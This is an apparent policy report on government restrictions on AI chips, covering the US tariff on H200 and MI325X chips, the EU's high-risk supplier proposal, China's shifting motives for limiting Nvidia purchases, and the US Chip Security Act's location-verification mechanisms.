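On January 14, 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain AI chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The tariff applies to chips from all countries, but only to those within two narrow ranges of performance. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) sets the ranges with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

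TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The tariff, which the government justified on security grounds, covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, both American designs, but not Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best-known Chinese AI chip. It applies to chips in two performance ranges. One requires a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,840, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X fits the other range. The government's fact sheet names both chips, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. The Ascend 910C's TPP of about 12,480 is too low for either range, and Nvidia's newest data centre chips are too fast for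 both.

Few American users pay the 25% tariff. The proclamation exempts chips for large data centres in the United States, as well as chips for research, startups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff applies mostly to chips that are not intended for use in the country. One example is an H200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan and Nvidia sends to China through the United States. Importers can often get a tariff refunded when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules this out, so the government keeps $6,750 on a chip worth $27,000.

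The tariff rate matches the 25% share of H200 sales to China that Trump had said the government would take. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff on chips passing through the country was probably a legally safer way to collect the money. The measure is formally an import restriction, but its main effect is to charge Nvidia and AMD for selling to China.

The official reason for the narrow tariff was dependence on foreign factories. According to the proclamation, the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Trump also announced a possible second phase, with broader tariffs after trade negotiations and relief for companies that invest in American production. That would be much closer to China's infant-industry policy. The narrow tariff took effect on January 15, 2026 and has no end date,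 though the president can change it at any time.

The United States has separate tariffs on Chinese semiconductors under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which deals with unfair trade practices. These tariffs grew out of complaints that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology, and have been 50% since January 2025. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative also concluded that China was unfairly trying to dominate the market for older chips, but set the additional tariff at zero until June 2027. Cassidy Levy Kent notes that the Section 301 semiconductor tariffs and the AI chip tariff cover entirely different customs categories. The Section 301 tariffs therefore apply mainly to ordinary chips, not complete AI servers.

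### The EU's plan for high-risk suppliers

On January 20, 2026, the European Commission proposed a new version of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. It would let the EU exclude suppliers because of "non-technical risks", meaning that a foreign government could use its influence over a supplier to steal data or disrupt services, even if the product has no known flaw. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) presents this as a replacement for differing national rules.

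The EU would first identify "key ICT assets", the components and systems whose failure or manipulation could seriously harm an important sector. The Commission could then designate countries or individual companies as a risk. After that, it could restrict the use of their products in those assets or order operators to remove them. The plan covers 18 sectors, including energy, banking, health, food and waste management, and makes no exception for small companies, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*. The most serious violations could cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

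AI chips could fall within these rules, but not automatically. Hogan Lovells lists semiconductors and cloud computing among the products and services the regime would govern, and Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) lists cloud computing as one of the sectors. A ban on Ascends in European cloud data centres would require the Commission to identify the accelerators there as key assets and Huawei as a high-risk supplier. So far the Commission has listed key assets only for telecoms networks. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers, though governments wanted a more flexible deadline, according to a Reuters report cited in Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

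Member states weakened the plan in late November 2026. They dropped the power to designate whole countries because they feared Chinese retaliation, according to a Politico report cited in Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Kitson (2026) explains in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* that the EU could still act against individual companies. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the retreat and suggested it could reduce the EU's geopolitical influence.

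The change matters more for AI chips than for telecoms. Under the original plan, designating China would have covered every chip supplier based in China or under Chinese control. Without a country designation, the Commission would need a separate case against each company. Huawei is an obvious candidate, but officials in Brussels may know little about most of China's other AI chipmakers. As of early December 2026, the proposal was not yet law, and Hogan Lovells expected adoption in 2027 at the earliest.

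### India, Russia and Taiwan

India requires companies to get authorisation to import AI servers, whether the servers are Chinese or contain Nvidia chips. In August 2023 the government announced that companies would need a licence to import laptops, tablets and servers. After industry and the US government objected, it switched to an online system that grants authorisations fairly freely. India is stricter towards China in public procurement. Since 2020, bidders from countries that share a land border with India, including China, have had to register with the government and pass security checks.

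Russia has told operators of critical infrastructure to move to "trusted" hardware and software by 2030, which generally means products on a Russian register. The rule covers servers but allows exceptions where no Russian equivalent exists. For AI accelerators, the exceptions probably matter more than the rule, because Russia can't manufacture advanced chips and gets Western ones only by evading sanctions.

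Taiwan's government has told public bodies to stop using information equipment from Chinese brands, including servers. This is a relatively small burden for Taiwan, since its own companies assemble a large share of the world's AI servers. These Indian, Russian and Taiwanese rules do not mention AI accelerators specifically, and apply to them only because they cover the servers that contain them.

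### How the reasons compare with China's

The American case for Section 5949 closely resembles the Chinese case against Nvidia's H20. The FAR Council reasonably argues that adversaries have "numerous opportunities" to introduce backdoors and malicious firmware during production, and that these are much harder to find once a chip is inside a product. But its argument is about what a hostile manufacturer could do, and it does not identify a backdoor in a chip from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. The CAC likewise based its accusation against the H20 on what American technology made possible.

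The EU's argument is based more on law than on engineering. Its grounds for concern about a country include rules on reporting software flaws to the state, weak judicial oversight and past cyberattacks, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*. China fits this description fairly well. Since 2021 it has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to MIIT within 48 hours, which could let state hackers use a flaw before anyone fixes it. The law is public, so others can check the EU's reasoning without taking a chip apart. China could make a similar argument about Nvidia, which must obey American export and court orders, and Chinese scholars have made one about Micron.

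The reason these governments most clearly share for their restrictions is dependence on foreign suppliers. It motivates China's domestic-chip rules and the American tariff, and CMS's *The CSA2* describes reducing undesirable dependencies as an explicit aim of the European plan. The Ascend guidance is an exception because it rests on the allegation that the chips were made illegally. China has never made that claim about Nvidia's chips and could not easily do so, because it has no control comparable to that of the United States over the software and machines that the rest of the world uses to make advanced chips.

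| Measure | What it governs | Main reason given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 5949 | Federal purchases | Hidden access | Bans start December 23, 2027 |
| US Ascend guidance | Use, in the United States and abroad | Breach of US export controls | Issued May 13, 2025 |
| US tariff on AI chips | Imports, mainly those that leave again | Dependence | Began January 15, 2026 |
| EU Cybersecurity Act proposal | Use in 18 sectors | Foreign influence and dependence | Under negotiation, December 2026 |

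China objected to the European plan at the WTO in June 2026, calling non-technical risks "highly unreasonable and arbitrary factors", according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting*, 2026). The criticism is partly fair, because a supplier cannot fix a risk that comes from its home country's laws. But the rules under which China reviewed Micron also count political interruptions to supply as a risk.

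### Evidence, appeals and limits

The United States and the EU compare better with China on procedure than on evidence. The American purchasing rule went through two rounds of public comment, and some of the eighteen responses to the first round led to changes, such as the extra year for products without an alternative. Under the EU's proposal, a company on the list could ask the Commission to reconsider and win an exemption with conditions such as outside audits. The Commission would also assess the economic effects before imposing restrictions. But BIIA's *The next link in supply chain regulation* warns that if a supplier misses a deadline for information about its ownership, the Commission could decide the question against it.

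Chinese companies have sometimes been able to challenge American restrictions successfully in court. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi challenged its place on a Pentagon list of companies with links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon had to disclose its reasons, which included a state award to Xiaomi's founder for helping to build socialism. A judge found the evidence too weak and suspended the investment restrictions that came with the listing, and the Pentagon then dropped Xiaomi from the list. In 2020, however, a court upheld an earlier federal purchasing ban that named Huawei. An agency had listed Xiaomi, whereas Congress had written Huawei's name into law. Congress has also named SMIC, CXMT and YMTC in law, which puts them in Huawei's position.

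The Ascend guidance offers much less protection. BIS issued it without seeking public comment, and American law exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. A company that stops using Ascends out of caution has no ruling to contest. The CAC's summons of Nvidia similarly discouraged buyers without formally forbidding anything, although BIS at least published its legal reasoning and named the chips.

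Section 5949 is the narrowest of the measures, since it binds federal agencies and their suppliers, gave them five years to prepare and lets them keep old equipment. China's ruling on Micron was also formally limited to sensitive users. The EU's measure would cover key assets in 18 sectors, which make up a large part of the economy. China's rule for state-funded data centres covers much more than sensitive work. The Ascend guidance applies equally to defence contractors and companies that run shopping apps.

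### Countries that have to choose a supplier

Most countries have no AI chipmaker of their own. When China blocks Nvidia chips, some of the orders go to Huawei, and that money stays in China. If Malaysia or Kenya blocked Nvidia chips, it would have to buy from another foreign company or do without. An import restriction could change which foreign government has influence over the country's data centres, but it would not remove foreign influence.

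This weakens the general security argument. Nvidia signs its firmware in the United States and Huawei in China, and each company has to obey its government. A country that worries about hidden access or interrupted supplies therefore has to compare the two risks. Military allies of the United States will usually find the American risk easier to accept, but a country that fears American sanctions may prefer Huawei.

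The choice is also unequal because, by the earlier estimate for training, a country that had planned a cluster of 10,000 H200s would need about 17,000 Ascend 910Cs instead, along with more electricity and engineers who know Huawei's software. Huawei has been limiting its sales abroad and might not supply that many. Buying half the chips from Nvidia and half from Huawei would reduce the damage if one of them cut off supplies. But the two kinds of chip do not work together easily in one training run, so the country would in effect have two smaller clusters.

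American pressure narrows the choice further. In May 2025, less than a week after BIS published the Ascend guidance, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The next day the minister's office withdrew the remarks, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascends in Malaysia. In the United Arab Emirates, the AI company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Access to American technology depended on keeping Chinese hardware out, so the result was similar to an import restriction, though neither country formally imposed one.

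The EU's position is closer to that of these countries than to China's, even though the EU is much richer and the Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines. No European company sells AI accelerators on a scale comparable to Nvidia or Huawei, so if the EU excludes Huawei, European data centres will depend even more on American chips. The original proposal could have applied to any country outside the EU, including the United States, but nearly everyone understood it to be about China.

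Countries in this position can still reduce the risk, whichever supplier they choose. Precautions that would protect a Chinese data centre against Nvidia, such as blocking outgoing connections and testing updates before installing them, work with chips from either country. They also do not require a government to prove that a foreign company has hidden anything.

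## Whether security, industrial policy or bargaining explains the restrictions

Chinese officials gave no reason when they told companies in January 2026 not to buy Nvidia's H200, and Reuters called Beijing's motives unclear in a report carried by GDN Online. Analysts have offered three main explanations for such restrictions. Governments may fear that foreign chips give outsiders access or that supplies will suddenly stop. They may also want to secure customers for their own chipmakers, or to have something to trade away in negotiations. These motives should lead to somewhat different behaviour, so what governments have done can help to tell them apart.

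### Fear of access or of a cut-off

Chinese regulators cited hidden access in the H20 case, and American officials cited it for Section 5949, which will bar federal agencies from buying certain Chinese chips. A government can reasonably hold this fear without having found a backdoor, because it can weigh the chance of sabotage against the harm:

expected loss = probability of sabotage × damage if it happens

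Suppose the probability of a shutdown is 1 in 1,000. If a shutdown would cost a shopping app 10 million yuan, the expected loss is 10,000 yuan, which the company might accept in return for a better chip. If it would stop a power grid and cost 100 billion yuan, the expected loss is 100 million yuan. So if fear of access explains the restrictions, they should be strictest for sensitive users and depend little on how fast a chip is or whether it trains or runs models. Officials might take more risk if domestic chips were scarce, but they would do so with shopping apps before power grids.

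The supply of a foreign chip can be cut off suddenly even if the chip has no flaw. Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025, after Chinese companies had built systems around the chip. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, surveyed Chinese commentary on the H200 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They quote the state newspaper *Economic Daily* as arguing that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had damaged. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell note that Huawei began replacing American technology after Washington cut it off in 2019, and argue that the later controls prompted a similar effort across China.

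A government with this fear would replace foreign chips as domestic ones became available, starting with its most critical systems. It would probably stockpile foreign chips in the meantime. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares a chip to a generator, which keeps running whatever its manufacturer later decides. A new American export rule would not stop an H200 already installed in Shanghai from working unless the chip had a kill switch.

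### A protected market

Yang and Tong give the bluntest version of the industrial explanation, arguing that the quality of Nvidia's chips had little to do with the block, which served "industrial policy and national power". Companies that cannot choose Nvidia have to help domestic chipmakers grow, however much worse the domestic chips perform. Chinese sources make much the same case in friendlier terms. Wang and Delach found that *Economic Daily* and the *People's Daily* presented domestic chips as the way to escape foreign pressure.

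If industrial policy explains the restrictions, we would expect officials to restrict foreign chips most where domestic ones are nearly good enough, and to allow them where no substitute exists. We would also expect them to tie approvals to purchases of domestic chips and to apply the rules to ordinary companies as well as sensitive ones. Proof that an Nvidia chip was safe would make little difference to their decisions.

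Jimmy Goodrich of RAND, an American research organisation, said China's desire for the best chips and its desire for domestic ones are "in conflict with one another", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Thrown Out of China* (2025). Wendy Chang, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, also sees Beijing balancing similar goals. Beijing let a few companies that build large models order H200s, while smaller companies with less urgent needs were drawn towards domestic suppliers, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

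### Leverage in trade talks

Refusing a product can be a bargaining tactic if the seller badly wants the sale. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Reuters that Beijing believes the United States badly wants to sell the chips and expects concessions in return for approving purchases. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group said Beijing was "pushing to see what bigger concessions they can get". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports* reported that some sources had also explained the earlier block on the H20 as a bargaining tactic.

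The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to loosen its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories need to make AI accelerators. If Beijing was holding back orders for Nvidia chips to obtain this memory, it was bargaining to advance its industrial policy.

If bargaining explains the restrictions, officials should be able to reverse them quickly, and changes should come around summits and tariff talks. There should also be some visible exchange, because the restrictions provide little leverage if nobody requests or receives a concession.

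### The record

| Measure | Who it restricts | When it eased | Evidence published | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Micron products (2023) | Operators of critical infrastructure | No known easing | A finding without details | Security, perhaps retaliation |
| China: Nvidia H20 and RTX Pro 6000D (2025) | Companies generally, with the strongest H20 warnings for government work | Companies were buying the 6000D by October 2026 | None | Industrial policy |
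| China: Nvidia H200 (2026) | Private companies, case by case | Partly in January and July 2026 | None | Industrial policy or fear of a cut-off |
| China: foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres (2025) | New projects with state money | No known easing | None | Industrial policy or fear of a cut-off |
| US: Section 5949, chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Not yet in force | An argument about what a manufacturer could do | Fear of access |
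| US: guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips (2025) | Users everywhere | Slightly softer wording within days | A legal argument | Enforcement of export controls |
| EU: proposal on high-risk suppliers (2026) | Operators in 18 sectors | Weakened in November 2026, before adoption | Legal criteria | Security |

Industrial policy is a weak explanation for the EU proposal as it applies to AI chips, because Europe has no large AI chipmaker that would gain from excluding Huawei's accelerators. It is a stronger explanation in telecoms, where Nokia and Ericsson would benefit.

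### Sensitive users and sensitive data

The Micron ruling was limited to critical infrastructure, as we would expect if the motive was fear of access. The later Chinese measures fit that explanation less well. Officials discouraged the H20 most strongly for government work, but they also told ordinary internet companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and some sensitive buyers still obtained them. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to procurement records described in ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). The purchase was small, and a laboratory can keep two chips off the internet, but officials could have found it in the procurement records.

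The Ministry of State Security warned the public in July 2025 about backdoors in foreign chips. *The New York Times* later reported that the ministry had helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026). The ministry may have thought the chips too risky for government offices but acceptable in an isolated training cluster. Even so, it can hardly have considered the danger serious enough to justify keeping Nvidia out of China.

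The condition that companies use H200s for training and domestic chips for inference could serve a security motive as well as protect Huawei's sales. Models learn largely from public text, whereas inference handles whatever users type, including private data. 권's *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (2026), a Korean article based on *The Information*, reports a further condition that the H200s process only public data, not sensitive material such as information about Chinese customers.

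Beijing did not apply this logic consistently. In September 2026 it signalled that it would approve large purchases of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a card well suited to inference, and no report mentions a similar limit on data. Fear of access probably influenced some of the conditions, but it does not explain the whole policy.

### Domestic supply and the shortage

Whether the motive is fear of losing access to foreign chips or industrial policy, restrictions should tighten as domestic supply grows. They did in 2025, when Chinese regulators decided that domestic chips matched the Nvidia chips available in China and told companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

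In 2026 Chinese output of AI chips more than doubled, but demand grew even faster, so Beijing partly loosened its restrictions. It did so without any announcement that Nvidia had fixed a security problem. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts domestic companies' supply for the year at about 3.5 million AI chips, including around a million made abroad, and demand at more than 5 million, a shortfall of at least 1.5 million. It also reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had been buying the RTX Pro 6000D, which regulators had told companies to drop a year earlier.

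Officials therefore seem to respond more to the size of the shortage than to domestic output. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export controls lawyer, told Feng that the July easing came partly because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. But the reported ceiling of 200,000 H200s would cover only about 13% of the shortfall by number of chips, though more by computing power. The same month, market sources told Liu (2026, *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*) that Beijing was pressing AI companies directly to use more Chinese chips.

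These dates do not show whether fear of a cut-off or industrial policy explains the restrictions, because either motive gives officials a reason to prefer domestic chips and buy foreign ones only when they must. The subsidies and the rule for state-funded data centres also fit both motives, because a government that expects another American ban needs a domestic industry whether or not it cares about that industry's profits.

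Beijing's treatment of stockpiles and rented chips is more informative. A government mainly afraid of losing access to foreign chips should have brought the H200s waiting in Hong Kong into the mainland and stored any it did not need. It should also have worried about the chips its companies rent abroad, since Washington can end access to those more easily than it can disable chips in Shanghai. EconoTimes cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that such rentals provided 23% of the computing power available to China. Beijing's import rules did not restrict these rentals, and Washington restricted them in November 2026.

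This suggests industrial policy, but not conclusively. According to Wang and Delach, some Chinese commentators worry that buying more Nvidia chips would tie companies more closely to Nvidia's CUDA software. Stockpiling would increase that dependence, so a government afraid of a future cut-off might refuse even chips that it could safely store.

### Summits and trade talks

Some of the dates fit the bargaining explanation well. The CAC opened its review of Micron on March 31, 2023, the day Japan announced export controls on chipmaking equipment. It announced the ruling on May 21, as G7 leaders ended a summit at which they had criticised economic coercion. In 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20 two days after trade talks in Stockholm. On September 15, during talks in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law.

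Timing alone is weak evidence of bargaining, because there were so many talks. American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur between May and October 2025. About 70% of the days from the first of these meetings to the Trump–Xi summit on October 30 fell within two weeks of a meeting, so a measure announced on a random day would probably have looked well timed. For example, Washington issued its guidance on Ascend chips the day after the two sides announced a truce in Geneva, but the guidance angered Beijing instead of helping the talks.

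The concessions governments exchanged are better evidence. After the October summit, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies. In roughly the same weeks, Chinese regulators told state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips. Beijing was apparently willing to trade away formal investigations while it tightened its purchasing rules.

The H200 offers another test of the bargaining explanation. Nvidia had still delivered none of the chips when President Trump travelled to Beijing with Jensen Huang in May 2026, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). If Beijing was saving the H200 as a concession, Trump's visit was an obvious time to offer it. Beijing instead eased the restrictions about eight weeks later, reportedly because of demand from AI companies. Supporters of the bargaining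 explanation could reply that Washington had not offered enough, but the explanation is almost impossible to test if both allowing and refusing the chips count as bargaining.

Bargaining helps explain why, in late 2026, Beijing was ready to admit millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards while keeping out hundreds of thousands of better H200s. A simple industrial policy would do the reverse, because it would keep out the chips that compete most directly with Chinese products. The US government approves H200 sales individually and takes a share of the proceeds, so refusing them puts some pressure on Washington. The RTX card complies with American export limits, and refusing it would mainly hurt Nvidia and its Chinese customers. A government afraid of being cut off would also have reason to prefer the RTX card, because Washington can more easily stop sales that need its individual approval.

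### Competing interests in Beijing

These inconsistencies may mean that Beijing has more than one motive. Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that China wants to push Nvidia out eventually but not yet. In Smith's account, as summarised by EconoTimes, Huawei wants the government to block American chips, while Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek urgently need them. This would explain why officials have repeatedly blocked and then allowed imports since mid-2025.

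The CAC, which is responsible for cybersecurity, led the action against the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, but by 2026 news reports mostly named MIIT and the state planning agency, which are responsible for industry and investment. The public argument changed too. When Bloomberg reported the July easing, a Chinese embassy spokesperson criticised the politicisation of technology. The statement, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), did not mention backdoors. Industrial policy is probably the main reason for China's restrictions since late 2025, though it is closely tied to the fear of another American cut-off.

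American motives are also mixed. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that Washington has expanded its chip controls partly to raise revenue, support industry and gain leverage in trade talks. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) accuse American officials of stretching the definition of national security. Even if both criticisms are right, some of the security concerns may still be valid.

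### Whether the motive matters

A company in Shenzhen that cannot get an H200 loses the same months of training whether officials feared sabotage or wanted to help Huawei, so the motive for the restrictions is irrelevant to its plans for this year.

How to change the policy depends on the motive behind it. Inspection or an open design could ease a fear of hidden access. Nvidia could, for example, let Chinese owners install their own signing keys and so decide which firmware runs on their chips. Large reserves or manufacturing inside the country could ease a fear of being cut off. If the restrictions are meant as leverage, a negotiator can offer tariff cuts or access to memory in return for lifting them. None of this would satisfy officials who want Huawei to have Nvidia's customers, and a safer, more reliable Nvidia chip could make them more determined to keep it out.

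Such an offer would also test the explanations. If Beijing rejected owner-controlled keys without naming a remaining flaw, the security explanation would look weaker. But inspection cannot rule out every hidden function, so the government could still refuse out of real concern about security. Where several agencies share the decision, better security might persuade the CAC while the planning agency still rationed the chips.

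## The US Chip Security Act and location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act is an American bill that would require companies selling AI chips abroad to keep checking whether the chips have been smuggled into China or another embargoed country. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill matters for import restrictions because a government that already suspects that American chips have hidden functions may see compulsory tracking as confirmation.

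### What the bill would require

Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the act in the House, drafted its latest public text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), in June for the defence bill. The amendment covers advanced AI accelerators that need an export licence, and computers containing them, if the maker designs or markets them for data centres. It exempts ordinary processors, network switches and workstation cards, so it would probably not apply to the Nvidia RTX Pro 5500s that Chinese companies have ordered by the million. It also exempts chips inside the United States and companies that only manufacture chips for others, such as TSMC.

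Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands in one. The mechanism must make it possible to check reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Commerce could accept any of these:

- Auditors periodically visit the data centre and count the chips.
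- An American company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce trusts periodically attests that it can account for all its chips. American companies must also show that they control the operation, repair and disposal of the chips.
- A trusted server measures how quickly the chip answers a signal.
- The exporter uses another method that Commerce finds convincing.

Under this text a company could comply through audits alone, though news reports often describe the bill as a tracking mandate. In July 2025 a draft published by the House Rules Committee added audits and company certifications to the accepted mechanisms. An August version, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), still required every exported chip to permit location verification, but the 2026 versions require only a way to detect diversion.

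Congress has also relaxed the deadlines. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the original bill with the version a House committee approved in March 2026 and blamed industry pressure for the delays. The June text made the reporting duty optional.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms become compulsory | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
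| Companies report failed checks and tampering | Required, within 180 days | Required, within one year | Commerce may require it |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Commerce imposes the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Required | Optional | Optional |

If the president signed the June version in mid-December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by mid-July 2027 and propose rules by mid-September. The location-check requirement would take effect by December 2027. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman wants this record to be mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty.

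The bill would not require kill switches in chips, but it would not forbid them either. The relevant clause only prevents anyone from reading the bill as an instruction to require features that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing disables or limits a device outside a permitted area.) Another clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact, so a future administration could still look for the authority elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, therefore overstates the restriction when it says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

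The 2025 Senate bill required the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of covered chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out. The June 2026 text has no such requirement. But the Senate bill was already public when the CAC cited American tracking proposals in its summons of Nvidia, so Chinese officials had some basis for suspecting that tracking could lead to remote control.

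### From a separate bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version a week before the House bill was introduced on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy partner of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, had endorsed it the day before. The full House did not vote on it as a separate bill.

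Supporters turned instead to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. In July Beijing denounced a plan to add three chip export measures to the bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That month the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version because of the war in Iran (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

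On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the first time for three chip measures, including the Chip Security Act, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, so Scott's was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The other two measures would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three, said every chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

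As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign of a final text or a vote on one. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed only earlier versions of the defence bill. Faisal reported that the compromise text could appear within days, so details of the June version might still change.

### How a reply time limits where a chip can be

The signal-based check, also called delay-based or ping-based location verification, relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It builds on remote attestation and has five steps:

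1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip answered.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks do the same. The chip must be somewhere inside all the resulting circles.

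Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = round-trip time / 2 × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

Suppose a company says it has a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from the chip in 3 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 km of Singapore. A reply through fibre from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the check rules out Shenzhen without anyone visiting Johor.

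The method cannot show that a chip is far away. A chip in Shenzhen could reply to a landmark in Hong Kong in about a millisecond, but its owner could delay the reply by another 30 milliseconds. The landmark would then calculate a maximum distance of about 3,100 km, which is correct but too large to be useful. A slow reply may be due to a distant chip, a poor connection or a deliberate delay. Inspectors therefore cannot check directly that a chip is outside China and must instead check that it is close to where it should be.

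The location of the landmarks therefore matters. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a single landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. A landmark in Johor could rule it out even if the reply took more than ten times as long.

### Accuracy and ways to cheat

Engineers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this prototype as successful but rudimentary and gives no figure for its accuracy. The accuracy figures in the public debate are estimates. According to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km), and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best case at about 20 miles (32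 km).

By the formula, a chip must reply within 0.8 milliseconds to be placed within 80 km, and within 0.32 milliseconds to be placed within 32 km. Replies this fast require a nearby landmark and a very direct connection. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a study of how to check where websites are, assumed that the edges of the network add about 5 milliseconds. Added to a round trip, that delay alone would widen the circle by 500 km. Data centres usually have better connections than this, but an accuracy of 80 km still seems to require favourable conditions.

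A recent test on a rented cloud accelerator gives a better idea of ordinary performance. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) compared reply times with the accelerator's true location and 11 false ones around the world. The measurements were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, but could not exclude the other two. This is probably good enough to distinguish continents and many countries, but not neighbouring data centres.

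Supporters say the method is hard to fool. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that an attacker can only add delay, which enlarges the area where the chip might be and so looks suspicious. This is largely right, but it depends on how the landmark converts time into distance. If the conversion allows for the usual detours, it uses a speed below 200 km per millisecond, and a smuggler with a private, direct cable could make a chip seem closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald warn about such fast connections.

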